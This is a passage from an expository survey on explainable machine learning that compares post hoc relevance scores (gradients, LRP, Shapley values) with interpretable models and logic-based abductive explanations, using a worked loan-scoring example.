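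Even the path a decision tree follows to a prediction can be a poor explanation of it. Suppose a lender's tree asks about income first and then, on both branches, refuses everyone with more than two missed payments. A refused applicant's path mentions income, although income made no difference. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, report that paths can contain any amount of this redundancy and that people will usually fail to remove it by inspection. They conclude that even supposedly interpretable models need computed explanations. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, likewise considers interpretable models and computed explanations complementary, because reading a model does not reveal, for example, which training examples influenced it most.

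Rudin and colleagues disagree. They argue that interpretable models do not need LIME or SHAP, the best-known tool for computing Shapley values, because such models already show which variables they use and how. This argument is convincing for the five-line rule but much less so for the deep tree.

### Rudin's argument against post hoc explanation

Rudin's objection to explaining unreadable models has three steps:

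1. An explanation that is simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere. If it matched the model everywhere, people could throw the model away and keep the explanation.
2. Users cannot tell where the two differ.
3. High-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or credit, should therefore not rest on such explanations.

Rudin illustrates the second step with an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time. A user who doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong cannot trust it for any case. Sheh and Monteath (2026) similarly write in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that people can generally find where an explanation deviates from the model only by probing the model with more inputs.

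As stated, the second step is too strong. Anyone with access to both the model and its imitation can run them on the applicant and see whether their outputs match. But this comparison cannot show whether the two produce those outputs in the same way, which is the problem in Rudin's best example. The news organisation ProPublica used a linear model that included race to approximate COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an imitation can use race as a stand-in for them and still predict well. According to Rudin, COMPAS may not depend on race beyond these correlations.

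Rudin also objects that explanations leave too much out. In one example, the heatmaps of one photograph for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost identical. Rudin and colleagues compare a heatmap to an estate agent who says the roof and the backyard determined the price of a house without saying how.

The conclusion also depends on an accurate, readable model being available. Rudin argues that a finite dataset usually allows many models of nearly the same accuracy, and that a large enough set of them probably includes a readable one. In data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. In a 2018 competition on credit data, entrants had to build an unreadable model and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well.

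### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a list of relevance scores decomposes a single prediction and does not imitate the model. The refused applicant's −5, −20 and +2 add up exactly to −23, the number of points by which this applicant falls below the average one. They do not predict anybody's score, so there are no other cases in which they could be wrong. Rudin's first step applies to LIME, which fits a small substitute model around each input, but not to a decomposition of this kind.

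*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) generalizes this idea by treating explanations as statistics of complicated functions. An average leaves out nearly everything about a dataset, but nobody calls it a false copy of the data. Rudin comes close to this view when she proposes calling such results "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations. The remaining disagreement is about how useful they are. Bordt and colleagues themselves complain that research papers barely discuss how these statistics relate to the questions people have.

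A decomposition can still give wrong scores in practice. Leblanc cites a fast algorithm for Shapley values in tree models that can assign a nonzero score to a feature with no influence on the prediction.

A partial explanation can be entirely true. In an appendix, Rudin describes a credit model that consists of hundreds of conditions, any one of which is enough for a refusal. A client with a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts meets one of them. The lender can show the client this condition alone, which is much simpler than the model, and Rudin accepts it as a defining reason for the refusal. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev apply the same idea to other models by looking for a smallest set of features that guarantees the prediction. So the first step of Rudin's argument holds only for explanations that are supposed to replace the whole model.

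A large network's prediction may have a short, true reason that no one can find. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, it is intractable to compute readable explanations that faithfully reproduce the model's predictions.

Oh argues that approximations can be valuable if people know their limits. A readable model also simplifies the world, so Oh sees no difference in principle between accepting one and accepting a simplified account of a complex model. This defence works well for science, which is Oh's subject. In the main example, researchers used heatmaps to form a hypothesis about pancreatic tissue in type 2 diabetes, then tested it with separate measurements. A refused loan applicant has no separate test of this kind. The applicant also wants to know what the lender's model did, so an error about the model matters more to the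 applicant than to the researchers.

### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Medicine has become one of the main areas of dispute. In *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) concede that post hoc explanations do not replicate a model's reasoning. But they reply that doctors' own explanations often don't match how they reached a judgement, and that an approximate account can still help a doctor anticipate how the output would change with the input. They do not claim that this fully solves the problem of unreadable models. *Harnessing Machine Learning for Accelerated Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, similarly reports that regulators increasingly find tools such as SHAP useful but generally do not consider them sufficient on their own.

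Researchers still disagree about whether making a model readable reduces its accuracy. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, say that it generally does, although they accept that simple models compete well on simple problems. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features, and the evidence from courts and credit supports this. Rudin also describes image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training images and are about as accurate as the networks they are based on.

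But for many large models, such as those that write text, no interpretable model of similar ability is known. In 2021, Rudin and colleagues themselves listed untangling the concepts inside neural networks as an unsolved challenge. They advise using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible", but this advice doesn't cover cases where it isn't possible.

The definitions have hardly changed. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, reports that the field still has no formal definition of either term. The benchmark study *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) also calls interpretability ill-defined and sorts its models by Lipton's three kinds of transparency. It limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable, which excludes the twenty-question tree.

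### What relevance scores add

If a model is simple and additive, its relevance scores can be read directly from it. In the five-line rule, the points are already relevance scores, and the lender's formula gives them once the averages are subtracted. Some readable models contain no such numbers. For example, one of the three rules that rivalled COMPAS predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20. The rule shows that age and sex produced the prediction, but not how much each contributed.

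Accurate relevance scores do not make a complex model's operations any easier to read. Sheh and Monteath distinguish knowing which attributes a model used from knowing how it used them, and they criticise Montavon and colleagues' Definition 2 as too narrow because it covers only the first. An applicant who sees "Missed payments: −20" learns which feature counted most, whereas "Each missed payment lowers the score by ten points" describes how the model works, and the applicant could use it to predict the score after one more.

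Relevance scores therefore cannot make a complex model interpretable by Lipton's definition of transparency or by Biran and Cotton's or Rudin's definition of interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim's looser wording would allow a list of scores if its recipient understands it. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* accepts scores only as implicit explanations, from which a person has to work out a reason. It ranks their explanatory power below that of logical rules and accounts of internal features, and above only that of explanations that point to similar examples.

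## Contribution as a share of the model's output

Definition 2 requires only the features that "have contributed" to a decision, not a readable model, and it leaves contribution undefined. Later in the tutorial, Montavon and colleagues present several formulas for contribution. Other researchers have proposed more, the best known being the Shapley value. Most of these formulas treat a contribution as a share of either the model's output or the difference between two outputs. Because they divide different quantities, they can produce very different lists of contributions for the same applicant.

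### Sensitivity to small changes

The simplest formula in the tutorial, called sensitivity analysis, squares the gradient:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i)²

Here R_i is the relevance score of feature i, and ∂f/∂x_i is the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes slightly. In the invented lender's formula, these rates are the weights 0.5, −10 and 2. Squaring them gives the refused applicant scores of 0.25 for income, 100 for missed payments and 4 for years in the job.

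The sensitivity scores add up to 104.25. This total measures how steeply the credit score changes around this applicant, not the credit score itself or any part of it. Montavon and colleagues illustrate the difference with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis identifies what would make the picture "more/less a car", whereas the more basic question is why the network classifies it as a car at all.

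In the loan example, squared gradients indicate which feature would move the score fastest, but they have some odd properties as an explanation of one refusal. Every applicant gets the same three numbers because the weights are the same for everyone. Squaring removes the sign, so the numbers do not show that missed payments lower the score. The numbers also depend on the units. If the lender recorded income in single units of currency instead of thousands, its weight would be 0.0005 and its relevance score 0.00000025, although the model would treat every applicant as before.

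### Dividing up the output

Taylor decomposition tries to divide up the output itself. It starts from a root point x̃, an input for which the output is zero, and multiplies each feature's distance from the root point by the gradient there:

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i at x̃) × (x_i − x̃_i)

*Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) explains that a feature gets a large score only if it differs from its value at the root point and the model is sensitive to that feature. The scores add up to f(x) for a linear function, but they generally leave a remainder for a curved one, so the explanation is only partial.

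Montavon and colleagues single out functions whose output doubles whenever all the inputs double. The lender's formula is one, and so are networks of ReLU units (units that output zero instead of any negative number) without constant terms. For these functions, they choose a root point right next to the all-zero input, and the formula simplifies to

R_i = (∂f/∂x_i) × x_i

This is usually called gradient times input. The refused applicant gets 0.5 × 30 = +15 for income, −10 × 3 = −30 for missed payments and 2 × 6 = +12 for years in the job. The total is −3, the applicant's credit score.

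But the formula has many other root points, and the one closest to the applicant is an imaginary person with an income of about 30.01 thousand, 2.71 missed payments and 6.06 years in the job. This root point gives scores of −0.007 for income, −2.878 for missed payments and −0.115 for years in the job, which also add up to −3. The years in the job now count slightly against the applicant. These scores are in the same proportions as the squared gradients, and the tutorial recommends the corresponding rule for networks whose inputs can be any real number.

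Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) makes the division one layer at a time, working back from the output. If R_k is the relevance of unit k, and R_(j←k) is the part that unit k passes down to unit j in the layer below, then the parts must add up:

Σ R_(j←k) = R_k, summed over all j

The relevance of unit j is the total it receives from the layer above. No relevance is lost or added between layers, so the scores at the input add up to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare this conservation rule to an electrical circuit, in which the current flowing into each junction equals the current flowing out.

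Conservation requires the shares to add up to the output, but it doesn't determine the size of each share. Suppose a network has a single refusal unit that outputs the credit score with its sign reversed, or zero if that would be negative. Its output for the refused applicant is 3, because missed payments add 30, income subtracts 15 and years in the job subtract 12. Three versions of LRP divide these 3 points as follows.

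| How relevance flows back | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to each signed input (LRP-0) | −15 | +30 | −12 | 3 |
| Only to inputs that push the unit up (LRP-α₁β₀) | 0 | +3 | 0 | 3 |
| Twice the output to those inputs, minus once the output shared among the rest (LRP-α₂β₁) | −1.67 | +6 | −1.33 | 3 |

All three obey the conservation rule, so it can't be used to choose between them. The tutorial's advice is largely practical. It reports that LRP-α₂β₁ worked well on one image network and that LRP-α₁β₀ was more stable on a deeper one. If neither is satisfactory, it recommends trying other rules and using a quality test to pick the best.

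### The Shapley value

The Shapley value requires neither gradients nor layers. It starts from a characteristic function v(S), which specifies what counts as the model's output when one knows only the features in the set S. The score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that do not contain i

where d is the number of features and |S| the number in S. The second bracket is the change in output from learning feature i once the features in S are known. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores add up to the prediction minus v of the empty set, the output when one knows nothing about the applicant.

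If unknown features take their average values, the refused applicant gets the familiar −5, −20 and +2 from the comparison with the average applicant.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that only one way of assigning additive scores has three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the scores and the starting value add up to the prediction.
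- **Missingness:** a missing feature gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's effect stays the same or grows in every combination of the other features, its score does not fall.

Researchers often cite this theorem as a reason to prefer Shapley values, but it takes the characteristic function as given. Someone still has to decide what the model's output is when some features are unknown, and researchers disagree about how to do this when features are correlated. Critics who start from formal logic argue that Shapley values can rank features wrongly even for a given characteristic function.

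### One applicant, several lists

The lender's model is linear, has only three features and is fully known, yet the methods give different scores.

| Method | Compared with | Income | Missed payments | Years in job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient | Someone almost identical to the applicant | 0.25 | 100 | 4 | 104.25 |
| Gradient times input | Someone with zero for every feature | +15 | −30 | +12 | −3 |
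| Shapley value | The average applicant | −5 | −20 | +2 | −23 |

Income counts in the applicant's favour in the second row and against the applicant in the third. It ranks last by squared gradients but second in size in the other two rows. A lender using the second row would give missed payments as the only reason for the refusal, while one using the third would also mention the low income.

All of these numbers are correct. An income of 30 thousand adds 15 points compared with no income and subtracts 5 points compared with the average income of 40 thousand. The second and third rows differ only because they use different references. If the Shapley calculation used zeros instead of averages for the unknown features, it would give +15, −30 and +12, the same as gradient times input.

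In larger models, LRP also relies on a reference, though its users may not think of themselves as having chosen one. Integrated gradients, another popular method, adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. Samek and colleagues show that for ReLU networks without constant terms, LRP-0 gives the same scores as integrated gradients along a straight line from zero and Taylor decomposition next to zero. Lundberg and Lee likewise describe LRP as a comparison with a network in which every unit's activation is zero.

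The lender refuses everyone who scores below 10, so neither zero nor the average is an obvious reference for explaining a refusal. One alternative is someone who scores exactly 10, such as a person with an income of 40 thousand, two missed payments and five years in the job. Compared with this person, the refused applicant gets contributions of −5, −10 and +2, which add up to the shortfall of 13 points. But someone with an income of 30 thousand, one missed payment and two and a half years in the job would also score 10, and that comparison gives 0, −20 and +7. Asking "why was the loan refused?" therefore narrows the choice of reference but still leaves more than one option.

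When features interact, changing the reference can shift all of one feature's credit to another. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁ × x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. Compared with (0, 0), each feature gets half the credit. Compared with (1, 0), the second feature gets all of it. They conclude that studies should report the reference they used. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) likewise calls a method complete only with respect to a given baseline, its word for the reference.

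### Continuity

Since several formulas are available, Montavon and colleagues propose two criteria for a good explanation. The first, continuity, requires nearly equivalent inputs to have nearly equivalent explanations. They measure violations by the largest value of

‖R(x) − R(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

over all pairs of different inputs x and x′. The numerator adds up the absolute changes in the relevance scores, and the denominator is the straight-line distance between the inputs.

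The tutorial's example is max(x₁, x₂), which returns the larger of two positive numbers. The output is 5.01 for both (5.01, 5) and (5, 5.01), but gradient times input assigns all of it to the first feature in the first case and to the second feature in the second. Squared gradients also jump, from (1, 0) to (0, 1). LRP-α₁β₀, applied to the small network that the tutorial uses to compute this function, gives (2.51, 2.50) and then (2.50, 2.51). Shapley values with a zero reference are the same.

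Montavon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network that recognises digits. As they moved a handwritten 2 across the image, the network's output changed fairly little, but the relevance of each quarter of the image fluctuated strongly under both gradient-based methods and changed reasonably smoothly only under LRP.

The continuity criterion assumes that the model itself is continuous, as the tutorial acknowledges. The lender's credit score is continuous, but its yes-or-no decision flips at 10, so an explanation of the decision may have to jump there too. The criterion also requires a measure of distance between inputs, so somebody has to decide how many thousands of income are equivalent to one missed payment.

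Whether a jump in the explanation is a fault also depends on the question. The output of max(x₁, x₂) equals the larger number, so if the question is which number would change the output when moved slightly, the correct answer switches where the two are equal. A gradual change makes sense only if the question is how to divide credit for the output.

Continuous scores can still be false. If the lender invented three numbers and gave them to every applicant, the explanation would be continuous. LRP's smooth result for the maximum also depends on how the network is built. For positive numbers, x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂) is the same function, but if a network computes it in this form, LRP-α₁β₀ gives (0.01, 5) for the input (5.01, 5), assigning nearly all the credit to the smaller number. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance", the requirement that models with identical outputs receive identical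 scores, among the standard axioms. LRP violates it here, which is a problem for a tutorial that aims only at a functional understanding.

More recent research treats continuity as one of several kinds of stability. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) use an index to test whether scores stay stable under small changes to the input, added redundant features, model updates and shifts in the data. They report widespread failures for popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, but intend the index to complement tests of faithfulness, not replace them. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) show that retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse the ranking of correlated features.

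### Selectivity and pixel-flipping

The tutorial's other criterion, selectivity, requires that the features with the strongest impact on the output get the highest relevance scores. Pixel-flipping measures this by removing the feature with the highest score, recording the new output, and repeating until no features are left. The faster the output falls, the smaller the area under the curve and the better the explanation. In a test on handwritten digits, Montavon and colleagues blacked out patches of 4 × 4 pixels and found LRP more selective than sensitivity analysis or simple Taylor decomposition.

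To remove a pixel from an image or an income from an application, the tester has to put another value in its place, and this value is again a reference. Montavon and colleagues warn that the result depends to some extent on how one removes features, and the loan example shows how much this can matter. Gradient times input ranks the features, from most positive to most negative, as income, years in the job, and missed payments. Shapley values against the average applicant swap the first two. The table shows the credit score at each step of the test, starting from the applicant's own score of −3.

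| Removed features become | Order from gradient times input | Order from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −3, −18, −30, 0 | −3, −15, −30, 0 |
| The average | −3, 2, 0, 20 | −3, −5, 0, 20 |

When features are replaced with zeros, the model's output falls faster if they are replaced in the order given by gradient times input. When they are replaced with averages, it falls faster in the order given by Shapley values. Each method does better when the test uses that method's own reference, so pixel-flipping cannot be used to decide which reference is right. Pixel-flipping also checks only the order of the relevance scores, so the result would stay the same if the lender multiplied the score for missed payments by a hundred.

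The test also assumes that the model still behaves normally on the altered inputs, so Samek and colleagues filled in removed pixels from their surroundings instead of blacking them out. All three methods they tested did far better than removing pixels at random, which is good evidence that heatmaps contain real information about a network. With integrated gradients, however, the output fell fastest at first and then levelled off. In a photograph of a Greater Swiss mountain dog, removing 10% of the pixels destroyed most of the evidence for the class, although the picture looked almost intact. Integrated gradients had found pixels the network was unusually sensitive to, but had not fully identified the pattern the network used to recognise the dog. A steep early drop can therefore indicate a weakness in the network more than a good explanation.

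### The impossibility theorem

People usually want relevance scores in order to answer another question. The refused applicant probably wants to know whether a higher income would help, and a radiologist may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affected a diagnosis. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether relevance scores can answer such questions about how a model behaves near a given input.

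The paper's main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the reference. It is linear, as the paper uses the term, if it meets a condition on models whose output is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature: each feature must get the score it would get if its term were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties under mild technical conditions.

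The theorem also requires a rich class of possible models. For any behaviour that the user wants to test for near the input, the class must include models that behave this way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks easily meet this requirement. Finally, the feature must be able to vary around its current value, and some of the reference inputs must lie outside the region the user is asking about.

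Suppose an applicant uses only the relevance scores to guess whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower the credit score. Let p be the lowest chance of guessing correctly across all models in which it would raise the score, and q the lowest chance across all models in which it would lower the score. By the theorem, p + q cannot exceed 1. A coin toss already reaches this limit, with p and q both equal to one half. If a rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model in which higher income raises the score, it is right at most 20% of the time for some model in which higher income lowers it.

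The proof uses the fact that scores depend on reference inputs far from the applicant as well as on inputs nearby. Suppose half the reference population earns 20 thousand and the other half 60 thousand, so the average is still 40 thousand. Two models treat the other features identically and award points for income as follows, with straight lines between the values shown.

| Income (thousands) | Points in model A | Points in model B |
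|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| 30 | 15 | 15 |
| 35 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 |

Model A is the lender's original formula. In both models, an applicant who earns 30 thousand gets 15 points for income, while the reference population gets 20 on average. Any complete and linear method therefore gives income a score of −5 in both. But a small raise increases the applicant's points in model A and lowers them in model B. Because the relevance scores are identical, the applicant cannot use them to determine which model the lender uses.

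Conversely, the score can change even when the model stays the same near the applicant. A model could match A up to an income of 35 thousand and then decline to 0 points at 60 thousand. The reference average would drop to 5, and the score for income would become +10. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that adjusting the distant part of a model in this way can always produce any desired score.

The theorem rules out several common inferences for rich model classes. A positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero does not guarantee that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's result. Likewise, a relevance score of zero for the watermark on the X-ray would not prove that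 the diagnosis was independent of it.

This is a worst-case result, and model B may be more contrived than the models lenders use. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also analysed a simple family of one-feature models that is too narrow for the main theorem to cover. They found that the sign of the score gives the wrong direction for more than a quarter of these models on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores revealed the direction of a feature's effect, or whether the feature had a substantial effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method was reliable on images.

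### What the theorem leaves standing

The theorem does not show that the scores are wrong. In models A and B, income does account for 5 points fewer than in the reference population. The error is using this fact to predict what a raise would do. Bilodeau and colleagues attribute part of the problem to completeness, because making the scores add up to a meaningful total generally doesn't help answer questions about changes.

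Linear models are also exempt, since their scores show exactly how the model behaves, provided the recipient knows the reference. In the lender's formula, the score for income is −5 and the applicant earns 10 thousand less than average, so each additional thousand adds −5 ÷ −10 = 0.5 points. An applicant who sees only the minus sign could easily conclude that a higher income would count against them.

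Gradients reliably predict the effect of sufficiently small changes, because they describe the model at the input and ignore distant references. The tutorial's question about "more/less a car" concerns such changes. Although gradients looked least like an explanation of the refusal, they are the safest guide to the effect of a small change, provided one keeps their sign.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs. A single query at an income of 32 thousand can distinguish the two models in the example, because model A awards 16 points and model B awards 14. Guarantees for more complicated tasks require many more queries. They estimate that about 20,000 are enough to test whether 5% changes in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can alter the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms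 and over 90% of real effects detected. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. The method also requires access to the model, which a refused applicant usually doesn't have.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) examines when scores are useful. It starts from the set of models that a recipient considers possible and that agree with the prediction. It defines an explanation as informative if learning it leaves a less complex set, with complexity measured by how well the set can fit random labels. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the recipient knows a limit on the depth and the set of test points is large enough. Gradients are uninformative for differentiable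 functions in general, but informative if the recipient knows that neither the output nor the gradient can change too quickly.

As a remedy, Günther and colleagues also suggest accompanying the gradient with a guarantee that explanations change only slowly within a stated distance of the input. This makes the gradient informative for a much wider class of models. Continuity is then information about the model that the developer gives the recipient, as well as a desirable property of the method.

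Under this reading of "contributed", Definition 2 supports relevance scores only if one has fixed a question and a reference. "Your income gave you 5 points fewer than the average applicant's" meets this condition, unlike "Income: −5", because the applicant can tell what the lender compared and could check the arithmetic. If the applicant wants to know how a raise would change their score, that is a different question, and the lender should run the model again with the higher income.

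## Relevance as membership of a sufficient set of features

A refused applicant may not care how many points they lost for each feature and may only want a reason that was enough for the refusal. Rudin's credit model can give such a reason, because meeting any one of its conditions is enough for a refusal. Researchers in logic-based explainability have turned this idea into a general definition, in which an explanation is a set of features rather than a list of scores.

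### Guaranteeing a prediction and changing it

An abductive explanation answers the question "why this prediction?". It is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, with no feature to spare. If v is the input in question, a set X guarantees the prediction when

f(x) = f(v) for every possible input x that agrees with v on the features in X

A contrastive explanation is a set of features, again with none unnecessary, such that changing only their values can change the prediction. It answers "why not another prediction?" in a narrower sense than usual.

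Suppose the invented lender's form allows at most 12 years in the current job. The refused applicant's income of 30 thousand and three missed payments give 15 − 30 = −15 points. Even 12 years in the job would add only 24, for a total of 9, below the pass mark of 10. Income and missed payments together therefore guarantee the refusal, and neither does so alone, so they form an abductive explanation. Each is also a contrastive explanation by itself, because the lender would have accepted the same applicant with one missed payment or with an income of 56 thousand.

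Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Otherwise, changing the features in the contrastive explanation could alter the prediction while the features in the abductive explanation stayed fixed, but fixing those features guarantees the prediction. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. A feature therefore appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation.

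Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. In the loan example, the applicant's years in the job are irrelevant to the refusal, although they added 2 points compared with the average applicant.

### A decision tree with four features

Marques-Silva and Huang's main example is a decision tree with four features, each of which is 0 or 1. The output is 1 if feature 1 is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. Otherwise, it is 0.

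| Features 2, 3 and 4 | Output if feature 1 is 0 | Output if feature 1 is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

One can find an abductive explanation of the output 0 for the input (0, 0, 0, 0) by fixing all four features and then trying to release them one at a time. With features 2, 3 and 4 held at 0, the output is 0 for either value of feature 1, so feature 1 can be released. Feature 2 must stay fixed because the output for (0, 1, 0, 0) is 1. Features 3 and 4 must stay fixed for the same reason, so the explanation is {2, 3, 4}.

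The only abductive explanation is {2, 3, 4}. Changing any one of these features is enough to change the output, so fixing a set that omits one of them does not guarantee the output. The contrastive explanations are {2}, {3} and {4}, and feature 1 is irrelevant.

Marques-Silva and Huang compute the Shapley values with a common characteristic function, the average output over all inputs that agree with the known features. They treat all 16 inputs as equally likely, so the average with no features known is 3/16. Feature 1 scores 0.172 and the other three score −0.120 each. The scores add up to −3/16, the change from the average to the actual output of 0. Feature 1 has the largest score in absolute value, even though it is irrelevant.

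### The case against SHAP

Marques-Silva and Huang conclude that Shapley values can mislead people. They argue that an irrelevant feature is unimportant because it is needed neither to guarantee the prediction nor to change it. A measure of importance should therefore give irrelevant features zero and relevant features a nonzero value. Exact Shapley values sometimes give irrelevant features a nonzero value and relevant features zero. SHAP approximates these exact values, so a more accurate approximation would not fix the problem.

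The calculations are correct, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature can outscore a relevant one in models with any number of yes-or-no features. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. In 61.72% of these functions, an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. This happens for only about 10% of all the inputs they checked, and the irrelevant feature has the largest score of all, as in the tree, for only 0.16%.

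*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) also examines two published decision trees, one for diagnosing a disease and one for judging whether fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for about 20% of inputs in the first and 17% in the second. These percentages are calculated over every possible combination of feature values, including some that may never occur in a real patient or fruit.

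### Whether an irrelevant feature should score zero

The argument depends on the claim that a logically irrelevant feature should get a score of zero. We can test this claim with a burglar alarm that has the same truth table as the four-feature tree. Feature 1 is 0 when the alarm is switched on, and the other three features are sensors. The alarm sounds if it is switched on and exactly one sensor detects movement, because several at once usually mean a passing lorry. If the alarm is switched on and no sensor detects movement, it stays silent. We would not say that it is silent because it is switched on, so the logical definition agrees with ordinary usage here.

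However, having the switch on does make silence less likely, and the switch's positive Shapley value correctly reflects this. The alarm is silent in 81% of the 16 possible cases, but in only 62.5% of those in which it is on. No other single feature changes the probability as much.

Marques-Silva and Huang anticipate the reply that the sign explains the odd result. They answer that feature 1 plays no role in changing the output either. That is true when feature 1 changes alone, but a sensor can set off the alarm only while the alarm is switched on. All three contrastive explanations therefore work only because feature 1, the "irrelevant" feature, has its current value.

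The later paper *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls scores misleading if any irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score or any relevant feature gets a score of zero. Under that definition, the calculations prove that Shapley values are misleading, but only in the sense that the values disagree with logical relevance.

Shapley values are harder to defend in another of their examples. A model with two features outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is 1. If feature 1 is 0, the output is −0.5 when feature 2 is 0 and 1.5 when feature 2 is 1. For the input (1, 1), feature 1 alone guarantees the output, but its Shapley value is 0. Feature 2, which has no effect while feature 1 is 1, gets 0.25. Feature 1 gets 0 because two effects cancel out. Learning feature 1 first raises the average output from 0.75 to 1, while learning it after feature 2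 lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. Reading the 0 as "no influence" would be badly wrong, and the signs of the Shapley values would not reveal the mistake.

The mismatch disappears in this example if one explains whether the output equals 1 instead of how large it is. The Shapley values are then 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2. The same change does not help with the four-feature tree, where it only reverses the signs.

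Defenders of SHAP seem to have published little in direct reply. Huang and Marques-Silva discuss the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance may measure different things. They respond that they cannot see what the scores could mean without misleading people, and they quote earlier researchers who promised that a feature with no influence would get a score of zero. But the scores do have a meaning. Each is the average change in the expected output when its feature becomes known. The promise also holds if "no influence" means that learning the feature never changes the expected output. Learning the state of the alarm's switch sometimes does change it, so the promise does not apply to the switch. The critics are right, though, that many readers will understand "influence" differently.

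In a 2025 paper, Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik offer a more practical defence of SHAP. They acknowledge the criticisms but point to SHAP's part in discoveries published in leading journals. Létoffé and colleagues quote this defence and reply that popularity cannot show that a method is rigorous.

### The cost of a guarantee

An abductive explanation has to hold for every possible input, including ones that never occur. If the lender's form allowed 13 years in the job, someone with the refused applicant's income and missed payments could score 11 and be accepted. Only all three features together would then guarantee the refusal, so the years in the job would become part of the explanation, although they helped the applicant. This would happen even if nobody with that combination of figures ever applied. Marques-Silva (2024), in *Logic-Based Explainability*, acknowledges that many inputs are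 unrealistic and describes how to address this by inferring constraints on the inputs and using them when computing explanations.

Another problem is that a feature can make a prediction much more or less probable without being needed for any guarantee, as the alarm's switch does. Marques-Silva describes probabilistic explanations, which only have to make other predictions sufficiently unlikely. Their main purpose is to shorten explanations that are too long for people to take in. Someone also has to choose a threshold, and the result can be odd. With a threshold of 80%, the empty set would explain the alarm's silence, because the alarm is silent in 81% of all cases.

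Abductive explanations are also often difficult to compute. Finding one is fast for decision trees and some other simple models. For random forests it is hard in the worst case, though Marques-Silva reports that modern logic solvers work well in practice. Medium-sized and large neural networks have been a challenge since 2019. Recent methods make more progress on these networks by considering only inputs within a certain distance of the original, so their guarantee holds only within that distance.

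### A different characteristic function

In 2023, Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed". They have since narrowed the charge. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, blame the characteristic function that SHAP uses, and not the Shapley value itself. They take their alternative from the study of voting power, where a coalition is worth 1 if it can win a vote and 0 if it cannot:

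v(S) = 1 if the features in S guarantee the prediction, and 0 otherwise

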